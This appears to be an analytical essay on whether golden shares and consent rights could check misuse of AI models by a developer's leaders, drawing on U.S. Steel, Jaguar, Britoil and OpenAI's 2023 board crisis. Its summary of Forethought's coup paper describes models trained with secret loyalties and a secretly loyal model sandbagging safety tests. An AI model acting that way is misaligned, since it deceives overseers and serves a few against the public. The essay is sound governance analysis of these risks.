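# Limits of an ownership veto against misuse by an AI developer's own leadership

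## Ownership vetoes and misuse that needs no sale

An ownership veto is a right, attached to a share or stake in a company, to block certain company decisions. The best-known kind is the golden share, a special share, usually held by a government, that carries the veto whatever its economic value. Governments have mostly used golden shares to stop unwanted owners from taking over oil producers, airports and arms makers.

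A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses a different problem because its leaders could gain a great deal of power by using the company's own models, without selling anything. Leaders here means the executives, the controlling owners and the few people acting for them. No recorded case so far involves both a state golden share in a leading AI developer and proven misuse by its leaders. The evidence on whether a veto would stop such misuse therefore has to come from partial cases, older firms and argument.

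### Where golden shares came from

The British privatisations of the 1980s made the golden share familiar. The Thatcher government sold utilities, telecommunications operators and defence companies to private investors, and in many of them it kept a single share with extraordinary rights. France, Belgium, Portugal, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands followed with their own versions, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's 2026 briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission, uses the term more loosely, for any special rights by which a government keeps influence over a company it has privatised.

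By December 1987 the British government held special shares in twelve companies, including British Telecom, British Gas, Jaguar, Rolls-Royce and Sealink, according to *golden shares* (1987) in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. Ministers explained these shares in terms of who would own the company. For instance, a minister said in Hansard (1984) that the share in Amersham International gave ministers "powers to prevent unacceptable changes in control".

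The usual terms were modest. According to a Treasury answer in Hansard (1996), the government could redeem the share at face value, usually one pound. No person or group acting together could hold more than 15 per cent of the company, and the board could strip the votes from any excess. Nobody could alter these clauses without both a shareholders' resolution and the government's written consent. Some shares, mainly in defence companies, added rules on the nationality of directors, foreign ownership or the disposal of important assets. The minister also said that the government could not use the shares to interfere in the day-to-day running of the business, had no vote at general meetings, and could speak there only about its own rights.

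A company's articles of association, its internal constitution, list the decisions that need the veto holder's approval, and each item on the list is a consent right. Directors must ask the holder before taking any of these decisions. The holder can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, and without approval the company cannot lawfully go ahead. Cable and Wireless, a telecommunications company, had such a list from 1983 to 2002. The examples in Cable & Wireless Communications' *Privatisation History*, all of which leave written records, are changes to certain articles, a voluntary winding-up, a material disposal of assets, and new shares with different voting rights.

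Jaguar's golden share dated from the carmaker's sale in August 1984 and let the Trade Secretary block any change to the 15 per cent limit until the end of 1990 (Hansard, 1986). In October 1989 several larger companies were interested in Jaguar. To lift the limit, a buyer needed 75 per cent of the shareholders' votes and then the written consent of the Trade Secretary, Nicholas Ridley. Ridley announced in advance that he would consent if the shareholders voted for the change, and told the Commons that nobody had asked him to. Opposition members asked why he had not traded his consent for guarantees. He replied that the golden share had never given any government control over the location of plants, research and development, or the development of new cars (Hansard, 1989). In an AI developer, misuse by the leadership would arise in research and new products, which are among the activities that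 Jaguar's golden share did not control.

Ridley was giving up a power, and so had some reason to make it look small. A year earlier, the government had got more out of its special share in Britoil, an oil producer. The Treasury announced in December 1987 that it meant to use the share to keep any bidder from controlling Britoil's board (Hansard, 1988). BP bought most of the ordinary shares anyway. Nigel Lawson, the Chancellor, then negotiated with the two companies and in February reported "an acceptable arrangement" (Hansard, 1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *British Remove Major Obstacle to Britoil Sale*, the government would leave its share unused as long as BP kept certain promises, including a headquarters in Glasgow for some of Britoil's operations. A veto can therefore secure promises about conduct, but it did so here because BP wanted control of the board and the government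 could block it. The holder of a veto has no such leverage over leaders who want nothing the veto covers.

Golden shares were a strong defence against takeovers. When the shares that capped voting at 15 per cent lapsed in the British water and electricity industries, buyers took over all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years, according to an Oxera study cited by ECGI. But the European Court of Justice gave 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and only two of the arrangements survived. Governments gave up the shares more readily where something else already protected the same interest, as a regulator with continuing oversight did in British water and electricity.

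### Refusing, knowing and acting

A right to refuse is one of three separate rights that an outsider might hold over a company. The second is a right to know what the company is doing, through access to its records, systems or staff. The third is a right to make something happen, such as removing an executive, ordering a halt or buying the business. If the outsider must use this third right whenever certain facts arise, it is an affirmative duty.

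Lawyers can combine all three in one instrument. In 2025 Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, gave the Australian government information rights, veto rights and a call option (a right to buy) over its shipbuilding subsidiary. According to ECGI, though, the government can exercise the option only upon a change of control. If it learned from its information rights that the managers were misusing what they built, it could not use the option to stop them.

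How far the right to refuse leans on the right to know is the subject of a well-known economic model. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They imagine a principal, say a board, and an agent, say the management. The agent proposes a project and the principal may overrule him. Each of them spends effort on finding out what the possible projects would yield. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Her best project would bring her a profit B. His favourite would bring her, on average, only αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

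E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

In the first term, the principal knows the projects and picks the one she prefers. In the second, only the agent knows them, and she approves his proposal because any other choice might be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.3. A principal with an 80 per cent chance of being informed can expect about 85. If that chance falls to zero, she can expect only the 27 that comes from the agent's choice, even though her right to overrule him is unchanged.

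The owner also cannot count on the developer's leaders to tell her what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed superior only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of his own benefit that he keeps when she gets her way and e is the probability that he is informed himself. The leaders of an AI developer know their own AI models about as well as anyone can, so e is close to 1, and even a moderate conflict of interest gives them reason to stay quiet. Formal authority can make this worse, since Aghion and Tirole find that an agent whose interests diverge from the principal's communicates more when she cannot overrule him.

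In the basic model, an ignorant principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal because even his favourite project does her no harm. But if some project would harm her, and the agent can prove that his is a different one, she can refuse everything until he proves it. A holder of consent rights can likewise withhold consent until it sees the relevant documents, so its veto also lets it demand information while a request is pending.

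But in Aghion and Tirole's model, even an uninformed principal always receives a proposal and can reject it. The holder of an ownership veto receives one only when the leaders' plans involve a matter on the list. The leaders have both formal and real authority over everything else, which would ordinarily include who runs which model inside the company and for what purpose. On those matters, the holder is worse placed than the uninformed principal.

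A holder with more information might meddle more, and Aghion and Tirole argue that the more often a principal interferes, the less effort the agent puts into finding good projects. They distinguish this from cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking simply makes the agent behave better. Secretly training a model to serve the developer's chief executive looks much like embezzlement. Asking a very strong model for political advice is less clearly wrong, and a holder who policed it would run into the usual drawbacks of meddling.

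All this is why a veto can hold the legal position of a company still while power moves underneath it. The holder compares the company with its articles, its share register and its title to assets. An executive who gets sole use of a much stronger model changes none of these. He may even be safer in his job because of the veto. Ridley explained that Jaguar's protections were there to let its management get on with the business without the distraction of unwelcome takeover bids, and a takeover is one of the ways in which outsiders get rid of managers. (It can also put a company into worse hands, so this is no argument for letting anyone buy an AI developer.)

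The veto could still be useful here because the leadership cannot amend it away. Founders or governments could write inspection rights into a company's articles and entrench them with a golden share. The share would protect the inspectors' legal position, but it would not ensure that anyone carried out inspections.

### Three channels, and a theory of how leaders might use them

Misuse without a sale can take three forms. The first is leaders using models for private advantage in markets, in politics, or against people who are supposed to supervise them. The second is secret deployment, which means running a model while hiding it from people entitled or expected to know about it. The third is capability hoarding, which means keeping much stronger models for a small group so that the group's lead over everyone else grows. One scheme can involve all three.

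In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, the fullest account of where this might lead. They ask how one person or a few could seize a state using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. Their three risk factors overlap with the three channels but don't match them exactly.

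The first is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty to whoever runs the institution. Rulers and executives have always needed people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI systems that replace the staff and obey one person remove that check. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management rejects this, arguing that limits would hurt productivity. The system will later carry out orders that are unethical but legal. This scenario falls mostly under the channel of private advantage, and it involves only decisions about staffing and product design.

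Secret loyalties are the second factor. A model has a secret loyalty if its training gave it a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The main danger the paper describes is that a chief executive tells obedient internal AI systems to build this disposition into the next generation, which passes it to the one after, until a later model is used in an army or a ministry. The public may use such a model every day, with only its loyalty hidden. How well outsiders can test for that loyalty is a separate technical question.

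The third factor is exclusive access, the extreme form of capability hoarding. Forethought expects it to grow because rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, and the first to automate AI research may pull far ahead of the others. Access would narrow inside that company too. Security is a good reason to keep a dangerous model from the public and even from most employees, but executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and they have much influence over who gets computing power. When Forethought wrote, companies already used models internally for months before release, and no rule required them to disclose publicly what those models could do.

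The factors reinforce each other. An executive with sole access to the best AI researcher can plant loyalties that nobody else has the skill to detect. A secretly loyal model can also deliberately underperform in safety tests, so that outsiders underestimate the capabilities the executive controls.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose some vetoes themselves, including contracts that would let a government veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and rules that would require developers to seek approval for some of them. These vetoes apply to what a company does with a model. Their other proposals are largely meant to help people detect misuse and act on it: audits for secret loyalties with access to training data, logs of how people inside the company use its models, disclosure of internal capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and shared access for auditors and legislators.

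### How much of this to believe

Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, and the paper argues from invented scenarios. It concedes that all three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that experts disagree about whether and when such AI will come. This objection weakens as models improve, but singular and secret loyalties also depend on a political choice by governments and armies to hand important work to AI, which they could decline to do.

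It is harder to judge whether misuse could be kept secret. In 2025 the authors thought it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of technical work and because the deception that developers could then train into a model was basic and easy to discover. They expect automation to remove the human witnesses, but they also accept that detection will improve and may keep up. I think, roughly as they do, that the outcome depends mainly on whether auditors will have tools and access as good as the company's own.

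Much then turns on whether auditors get tools and access as good as the company's own.

Competition is another reason for doubt. If several companies have models of similar strength, each can notice and resist what the others do. The authors agree that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but they still see a serious risk with several projects. They are also unsure how large an advantage AI will have over people in politics and strategy, and much of the argument about exclusive access depends on that advantage.

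Hoarding is hard to identify from outside because it looks just like prudence. A company that keeps a model with strong hacking skills from the public may be doing the right thing. Forethought advises against sharing military capabilities widely, but objects to one actor having sole access. Outsiders therefore can't conclude much from the fact that a model is withheld until they learn who can use it, for what, and who oversees that use.

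These doubts apply most strongly to a coup. Lesser misuse, such as an executive using an unreleased model to get ahead of a regulator, a rival or a board member, requires no robot army or secret loyalty. The holder of a golden share would be no more likely to be asked for consent to it than to a coup.

### Four questions for each case

Internal use of a model will usually not need the veto holder's consent at any step. But large schemes cost money, and raising it may mean issuing shares, so it is worth checking whether any step involved a decision the veto covers, and whether the request for consent would have told the holder anything about the misuse.

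A board seat, a right to inspect records or a protected whistleblower might each have been enough for the veto holder to learn of the misuse. A right to ask questions is less useful if nobody had a reason to ask.

A holder that can only refuse a sale can do little about misuse it knows of. Even a holder that can order a halt may hesitate. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets an agent go ahead and can stop him later at a cost. She does so only when the loss from letting him continue is greater than that cost. Stopping a leading AI developer would be expensive, so a state that is free to choose might tolerate a lot of misuse. So it matters whether anyone had a duty to act.

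An ownership veto may come too late to stop misuse inside a company. Jaguar's buyers had to wait for a shareholders' vote and a minister's consent, so the veto could be used before the sale went through. Misuse inside a company does not have to wait for anyone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. By the time the government sees the monopoly and tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the factories, and he orders them to make drones.

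## The U.S. Steel golden share, read as terms for an AI developer

The British golden shares were mostly meant to block unwanted owners. In June 2025 the United States government took its first golden share, in U.S. Steel, with consent rights that extend to steel prices and workers' pay. The U.S. Steel share is a better guide than Jaguar's to what a government might ask of an AI developer today.

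The U.S. government received its golden share in exchange for allowing a foreign takeover of U.S. Steel. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy the company in December 2023, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump allowed it in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The agreement is confidential, but Nippon Steel's *Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) gives its main terms. The government holds one share, which it cannot transfer and which pays no dividend. It may appoint one director to a board of up to nine, and it has consent rights but no other vote.

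### The ten consent rights

U.S. Steel's charter of June 2025, reproduced in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, contains ten consent rights. For the actions they cover, the company needs written consent from Trump or his designee while he is president, and the consent of the Treasury and the Commerce Department at other times. Any covered action taken without that consent is "null and void". The table sets each right beside its nearest equivalent for an AI developer.

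| | Without consent, U.S. Steel may not | An AI developer might not | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | change its charter | change its charter | legal |
| b | change its name, or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the US | move its headquarters or legal home abroad | legal |
| c | reduce, waive or delay the investments listed in the charter | cut or delay listed spending on data centres, security or safety research | operating |
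| d | close, idle or sell its Granite City works before June 2027, or other plants before June 2035, with exceptions | shut down, mothball or sell a data centre or a model | operating or transaction |
| e | go against official recommendations on trade cases | go against official recommendations on, say, exports | operating |
| f | make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | buy a rival developer | transaction |
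| g | let its average spot price over six months fall below 85 per cent of a published index | sell access to its models far below the market price | operating |
| h | take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with exceptions | take money from a foreign state | transaction |
| i | cut employees' base pay before June 2030 | cut employees' base pay | operating |
| j | materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the US, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | change its chip or cloud suppliers, with the same exception | operating |

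Half of the items on the list concern only operating decisions, so an ownership veto can cover more than sales and mergers. A government can ask for a consent right over almost anything. Lawyers told S&P Global (2025) that many of these terms often appear in agreements on foreign takeovers, but that the golden share and the president's direct role were unusual.

Nearly all of the golden share's operating clauses protect against a foreign owner letting the American business shrink. They forbid the company to cut investment, production or pay. The leaders of an AI developer could misuse its models while increasing all three.

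### How the government used its veto

U.S. Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close its steelworks at Granite City, Illinois, putting 800 jobs at risk, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan, he called the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and told him that he would not allow the closure and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on the Wall Street Journal's sources.

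The White House later confirmed that it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the share, Transport Topics reported. Nippon Steel's president admitted to a "minor difference in views" about the golden share's authority but did not elaborate, according to Kitco's *Nippon Steel sees small gap with Washington over US Steel's golden share* (2025). The charter exempts temporary idling, which may have left room for disagreement.

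Granite City is good evidence that an ownership veto can change an operating decision even when nothing is being sold, but the circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. The charter names the plant. The company had announced the closure, which it could hardly have hidden from 800 workers, and the plant was still operating when Lutnick called. An executive at an AI developer can give an unreleased model to a few trusted employees without announcing it, and they can start work the same afternoon.

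### What the same terms would stop at an AI developer

Some of the terms apply easily to an AI developer. A developer with clause (b) in its charter could not move its legal home abroad without the golden share holder's consent. Clause (f) would let the holder stop it from buying a large American rival.

It is less clear whether the veto covers a sale of the whole company, because none of the ten clauses mentions one. The article's opening words cover changes made "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", so a merger that rewrote the charter would need consent, but a buyer who left the charter unchanged might not need it. The government could still review a foreign buyer under the law it used to review Nippon Steel's purchase, but that law would not cover an American buyer. A government drafting terms for an AI developer would be wise to add an express clause on changes of control,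 or a cap on any one holder's votes like the British 15 per cent.

Suppose next that a founder wants the developer to sell its best model to a new firm of his own. He needs the model's weights, the numbers set in training, since anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Clause (d) forbids the sale of a "Production Location", which in a steel company means a plant. If the drafters extended the clause to weights, the founder would need consent.

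Voiding a sale would be a weaker penalty for model weights than for a steelworks. The company would still own the steelworks and could retake it, but voiding a sale of weights would not remove the copy that the founder's firm already has and may have been running for months. The clause would therefore have to prevent the sale by deterring the lawyers, lenders and investors whom the founder needs for the deal.

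### Why a transaction veto might be enough

Arguably, this secrecy matters little in the end, because an executive with private use of a strong model has an advantage only while that model stays ahead. To keep the advantage, he must train successors, and few companies can fund the necessary chips, buildings, electricity and skilled people themselves. Outside investors will want shares, and a company that has run out of authorised shares must change its charter to issue more, which triggers clause (a). In Forethought's robot-factory scenario, the company raises trillions of dollars before it builds the factories. A holder with a veto over new shares could refuse to allow them while the scheme was still mostly software.

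An executive who wants to keep his power even if the board dismisses him must also move the model, the contracts or the staff into something he owns, and each of these moves leaves a legal record. On this view, the holder of the golden share does not have to catch anybody misusing a model, because it can wait for the request for consent that must eventually come.

This is right about leaders who want to leave with the model, but much less convincing about leaders who stay. Their company already has the chips and will keep buying more for ordinary reasons. It may be able to pay for them from revenue or with loans, and U.S. Steel's list does not restrict borrowing, apart from some help from the Japanese government. Even when the company needs consent to issue new shares, its request will describe a data centre, and a data centre for a private team looks just like one for paying customers. A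 government that wants more data centres will probably approve the request.

Some advantages also don't need to last. If a private team uses a model to win an election or defeat an inquiry into the company, the executive has what he wanted before the company next raises money.

Still, when a company repeatedly needs consent, the holder of the veto can demand something in return. BP made promises about Britoil because it needed the British government not to use its golden share. If an AI developer needed consent to issue new shares, the holder of that right could likewise approve them only if the company let inspectors see how its leaders used unreleased models. This may be the most valuable use of a transaction veto against internal misuse, though the protection would come from the inspectors.

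### Deals that are almost sales

Leaders who wanted to avoid the veto could grant an exclusive licence to a model instead of selling it. The developer would keep legal title to the weights, but only the founder's new firm would be allowed to use them. This would have much the same effect as a sale, but U.S. Steel's clause (d) lists only "close, idle or sell". An AI developer's terms could add licences and any other transfer of control.

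An access agreement is a harder case. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the founder's firm use the model for free. Clause (g), the price floor, applies to an average price, so it can allow some free use. If the average is weighted by volume and all paying customers pay exactly the index price, a developer that gives away a fraction f of its output has an average price of (1 − f) times the index. This stays at or above 85 per cent of the index as long as f is no more than 15 per cent. The founder could therefore get up to 15 per cent of the developer's output for free without anyone needing consent.

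The floor also covers only spot sales, which made up 24 per cent of U.S. Steel's flat-rolled sales in 2024, according to S&P Global. A founder could avoid a similar floor by signing a long-term contract. A better clause would require consent for any deal between the developer and its own leaders or their firms, whatever the price. Such a deal at least has two parties and a contract that an auditor could find.

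Copying the weights from one computer to another inside the company involves neither, and nor does moving computing power between teams. Clause (c) might apply if the charter promised a definite amount of computing power to, say, safety research and the leaders diverted it. But U.S. Steel's investment schedule allots sums of money to particular sites, such as $3.1 billion for Gary Works in Indiana, according to Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025). An AI developer could spend all the money required by such a schedule and still let its chief executive decide who used the machines.

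### A private team with a private model

A hypothetical developer's charter contains all ten clauses in their AI form. The developer has trained a model that is much better at planning, persuasion and hacking than any model on sale. The chief executive postpones the release, citing security. He gives twelve employees sole use of the model and a tenth of one data centre, and they report only to him. They use the model to work out how to weaken a regulator, which of the company's directors might vote to dismiss him, and what would change those directors' minds.

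He has not touched the charter (a) or moved the company (b). The data centre opened on time and on budget, so he has not reduced or delayed an investment (c). The model is running day and night, and he could call the delay temporary, though one might argue that he has "idled" it by holding it back (d). He has had no official recommendation to go against (e). He has bought no rival (f). The team pays nothing for the model, but the team is part of the company, so there is no sale to which a price floor could apply (g). There is no foreign money (h), and the twelve have had a pay rise, which is allowed (i). They run the model on the same chips from the same suppliers as everyone else (j). If he had changed suppliers for their sake, he could have said it was for the good of the company, and the holder would have needed evidence of his real intentions to contradict him.

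The executive therefore never has to ask for the government's consent. The government would still have its director, who can question the board, but the director has one of nine votes and may not know there is anything to ask about. U.S. Steel also has a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, who supervise compliance with the security agreement and report to the board and the government. The same committee at an AI developer could report no violations in this case, because the executive has complied with every term.

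### Writing a consent right over internal use

The obvious remedy is an eleventh clause, which in its simplest form would forbid the developer to use any model internally without the holder's consent. The developer's engineers use models all day, so the holder would have to either answer more requests than it could handle or give a general consent once a year. That general consent would also cover the chief executive's team.

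The clause therefore needs a threshold. U.S. Steel's price floor has a good one, with a percentage, a period and an index that somebody outside the company publishes. No outsider publishes an index of unreleased models, because no outsider has tested them. Nor is a small number of users enough to go by, since every new model starts with a few. A more careful draft might read:

> No group of fewer than fifty people may have sole use of a covered model for more than thirty days without the holder's written consent. A covered model is one that beats the company's best public model by a set margin on tests the holder chooses. The company must notify the holder within three days of a model passing that margin, and must keep full records of who uses the model and for what.

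Only the first sentence of the clause is a veto. The rest sets up monitoring, with rules for what the company must test, report and record. The chief executive could easily cheat these rules by adding forty employees who never log in, or by having the model do badly on the tests on purpose. He also controls the people who keep the records. To catch him, the holder would need its own people to repeat the tests, read the logs and talk to staff in private.

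The *Harvard Law Review* analysis notes that the statute behind the U.S. Steel agreement requires such agreements to allow effective monitoring of compliance. In a November 2025 letter to the company's general counsel, Trump (2025) wrote that the government "must closely monitor U.S. Steel", and he named an under secretary of commerce to exercise his consent rights and a Commerce Department lawyer as the government's director. A government that needs people to monitor a steelmaker is unlikely to manage without them at an AI developer, whose most important product can't be seen from outside the company.

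The veto would still add to the monitoring, because an inspector who found the private team would have to prove only that nobody had signed a consent, not that the team's work was wrong. This would move the case closer to embezzlement in Aghion and Tirole's sense, where both sides know in advance what is forbidden. But declaring the use "null and void" would not undo it, because the team would already have its plans and its knowledge of the directors. The holder would also need the power to cut off access or remove the executive. The published terms of the U.S. Steel share let the government remove only the director it appointed.

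Such a clause would be difficult to get. The government had leverage over Nippon Steel because the purchase needed approval, and even then the companies had to agree to the terms. An American developer with no foreign buyer needs no such approval, and its own leaders would have to agree to let outsiders watch what they do.

It also matters whose consent the developer's leaders would need. Techdirt objects that U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump by name, which it sees as handing control of a company to one politician. Stephen Heifetz, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, told S&P Global that one could argue this makes little difference, since the agencies answer to the president anyway. He may be right about steel. But with an AI developer, the president might want the private model for himself, and a chief executive who needed his signature could offer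 to share it. The consent right would then make their arrangement lawful. A wider veto would be safer if two independent bodies had to consent, or if the holder had to report each consent to the legislature.

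## OpenAI's board before November 2023: full power, little information

The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had far more power than the American government has over U.S. Steel. It controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it did in November 2023. Altman returned five days later, and several of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

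OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Four years later it created a for-profit subsidiary and said that the nonprofit would govern it, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The subsidiary developed the software under the nonprofit's control (Fortune, 2025). Unlike the holder of a golden share, the nonprofit's directors therefore did not have to wait to be asked for consent. They could question the chief executive about anything and replace him if they no longer trusted his answers.

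Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But she testified that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had full formal authority but, without that information, little real authority.

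McCauley was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity to enrich themselves. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Several former directors and executives testified under oath, many of them in recorded depositions.

### What the directors did not know

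OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, not from the company's leadership, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Reports of her deposition give slightly different, possibly compatible accounts of how the news reached her. The Verge's Elizabeth Lopatto writes that Toner saw screenshots on Twitter, while a report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* says an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

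Toner said she was used to the board not being well informed, and had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony is weaker on its own, but it matches Toner's account.

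The remaining disputes about models concern OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal committee shared with Microsoft that reviewed models before release. Press reports have confused two of these disputes with each other.

The earlier one concerns GPT-4. Microsoft tested the model in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. It is based on interviews with insiders, not sworn testimony.

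The later dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. A lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, TechYes reported. McCauley described the same claim and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

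According to one press report of McCauley's deposition, reposted by Sarkari Forms, Altman made this claim before the model's "launch in India". The report probably combines the place from the first dispute with the excuse from the second. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than the witnesses and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer assumed that Molo would prove the facts.

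The two disputes need different remedies. The directors needed someone to tell them that a model was running in India. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, someone had to check a reason Altman had given, and Murati could do that because she worked with the lawyer concerned. A director who heard only Altman's version would have had little cause to call the legal department.

The directors might have learned less than they expected even from accurate reports of the committee's decisions. According to Lopatto, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there was no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the committee's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

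The board also lacked information about Altman's finances. Toner said on a podcast that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Altman gave up control of the fund, which was worth $175 million, in April 2024. At the trial, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with other companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A consent right over deals with the company's own leaders could cover such dealings, but its holder would need to know what those leaders own.

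### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said there had been a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said there were surely times in his life when he had not. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the nonprofit still controlled the company and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. They also called Zico Kolter, who said he had not seen OpenAI put profit before safety, though he joined the board only in August 2024.

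The witnesses against Altman had their own reasons to criticize him. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats when he returned, and Murati now runs a rival startup. But Murati had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she said her criticism was entirely about management. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had signed a letter asking for Altman's return, yet he confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Because these witnesses wanted different things in 2023, their evidence is harder to dismiss as a grudge. Even if Altman is right that there were only misunderstandings, the directors were still short of information.

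On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said substantial evidence supported it, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). He said he would appeal.

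The verdict did not settle whether Altman misled the board. The jurors found that Musk had known as early as 2021, before ChatGPT came out, of the conduct he was suing over, so they did not have to decide whether that conduct was wrong. A ruling on the charitable trust might not have answered the question either, since a chief executive can mislead his directors without breaching a charitable trust. The judge had also told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*.

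### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Toner testified that the board's decision started when Sutskever confided some of these concerns. She said the cause was a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single event.

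The board voted to dismiss Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. It dismissed him on Friday 17 November, minutes before it told the public, according to Brockman's account in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. The board said in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

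Over the weekend the two sides discussed whether Altman might return. Murati was in touch with him about this while privately supporting the board's original decision. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

By Monday 20 November Microsoft had announced a new subsidiary that OpenAI's staff could join. More than 750 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to move there unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Sutskever was among them, and testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Talks went on through Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman had his job back.

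### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had the right to dismiss Altman. Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. But the directors could not make anyone work for his successor. Murati said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the staff had left, the nonprofit would still have owned the company and its models, but it would have had few people to run them.

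Many employees also had money at stake. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified in 2026 that his holding was worth more than $50 million. Forethought counts human staff as a check on leaders, but OpenAI's staff threatened to resign to get their leaders reinstated.

The staff's threat to leave was believable because Microsoft could employ them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI with computing power, and earlier in 2023 it had invested $10 billion and obtained wider rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI's directors had approved that contract, and Zilis voted for it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A veto over large transactions could have covered the contract, but the directors already had a say in it and agreed to make OpenAI more dependent on the company that would later offer its staff jobs.

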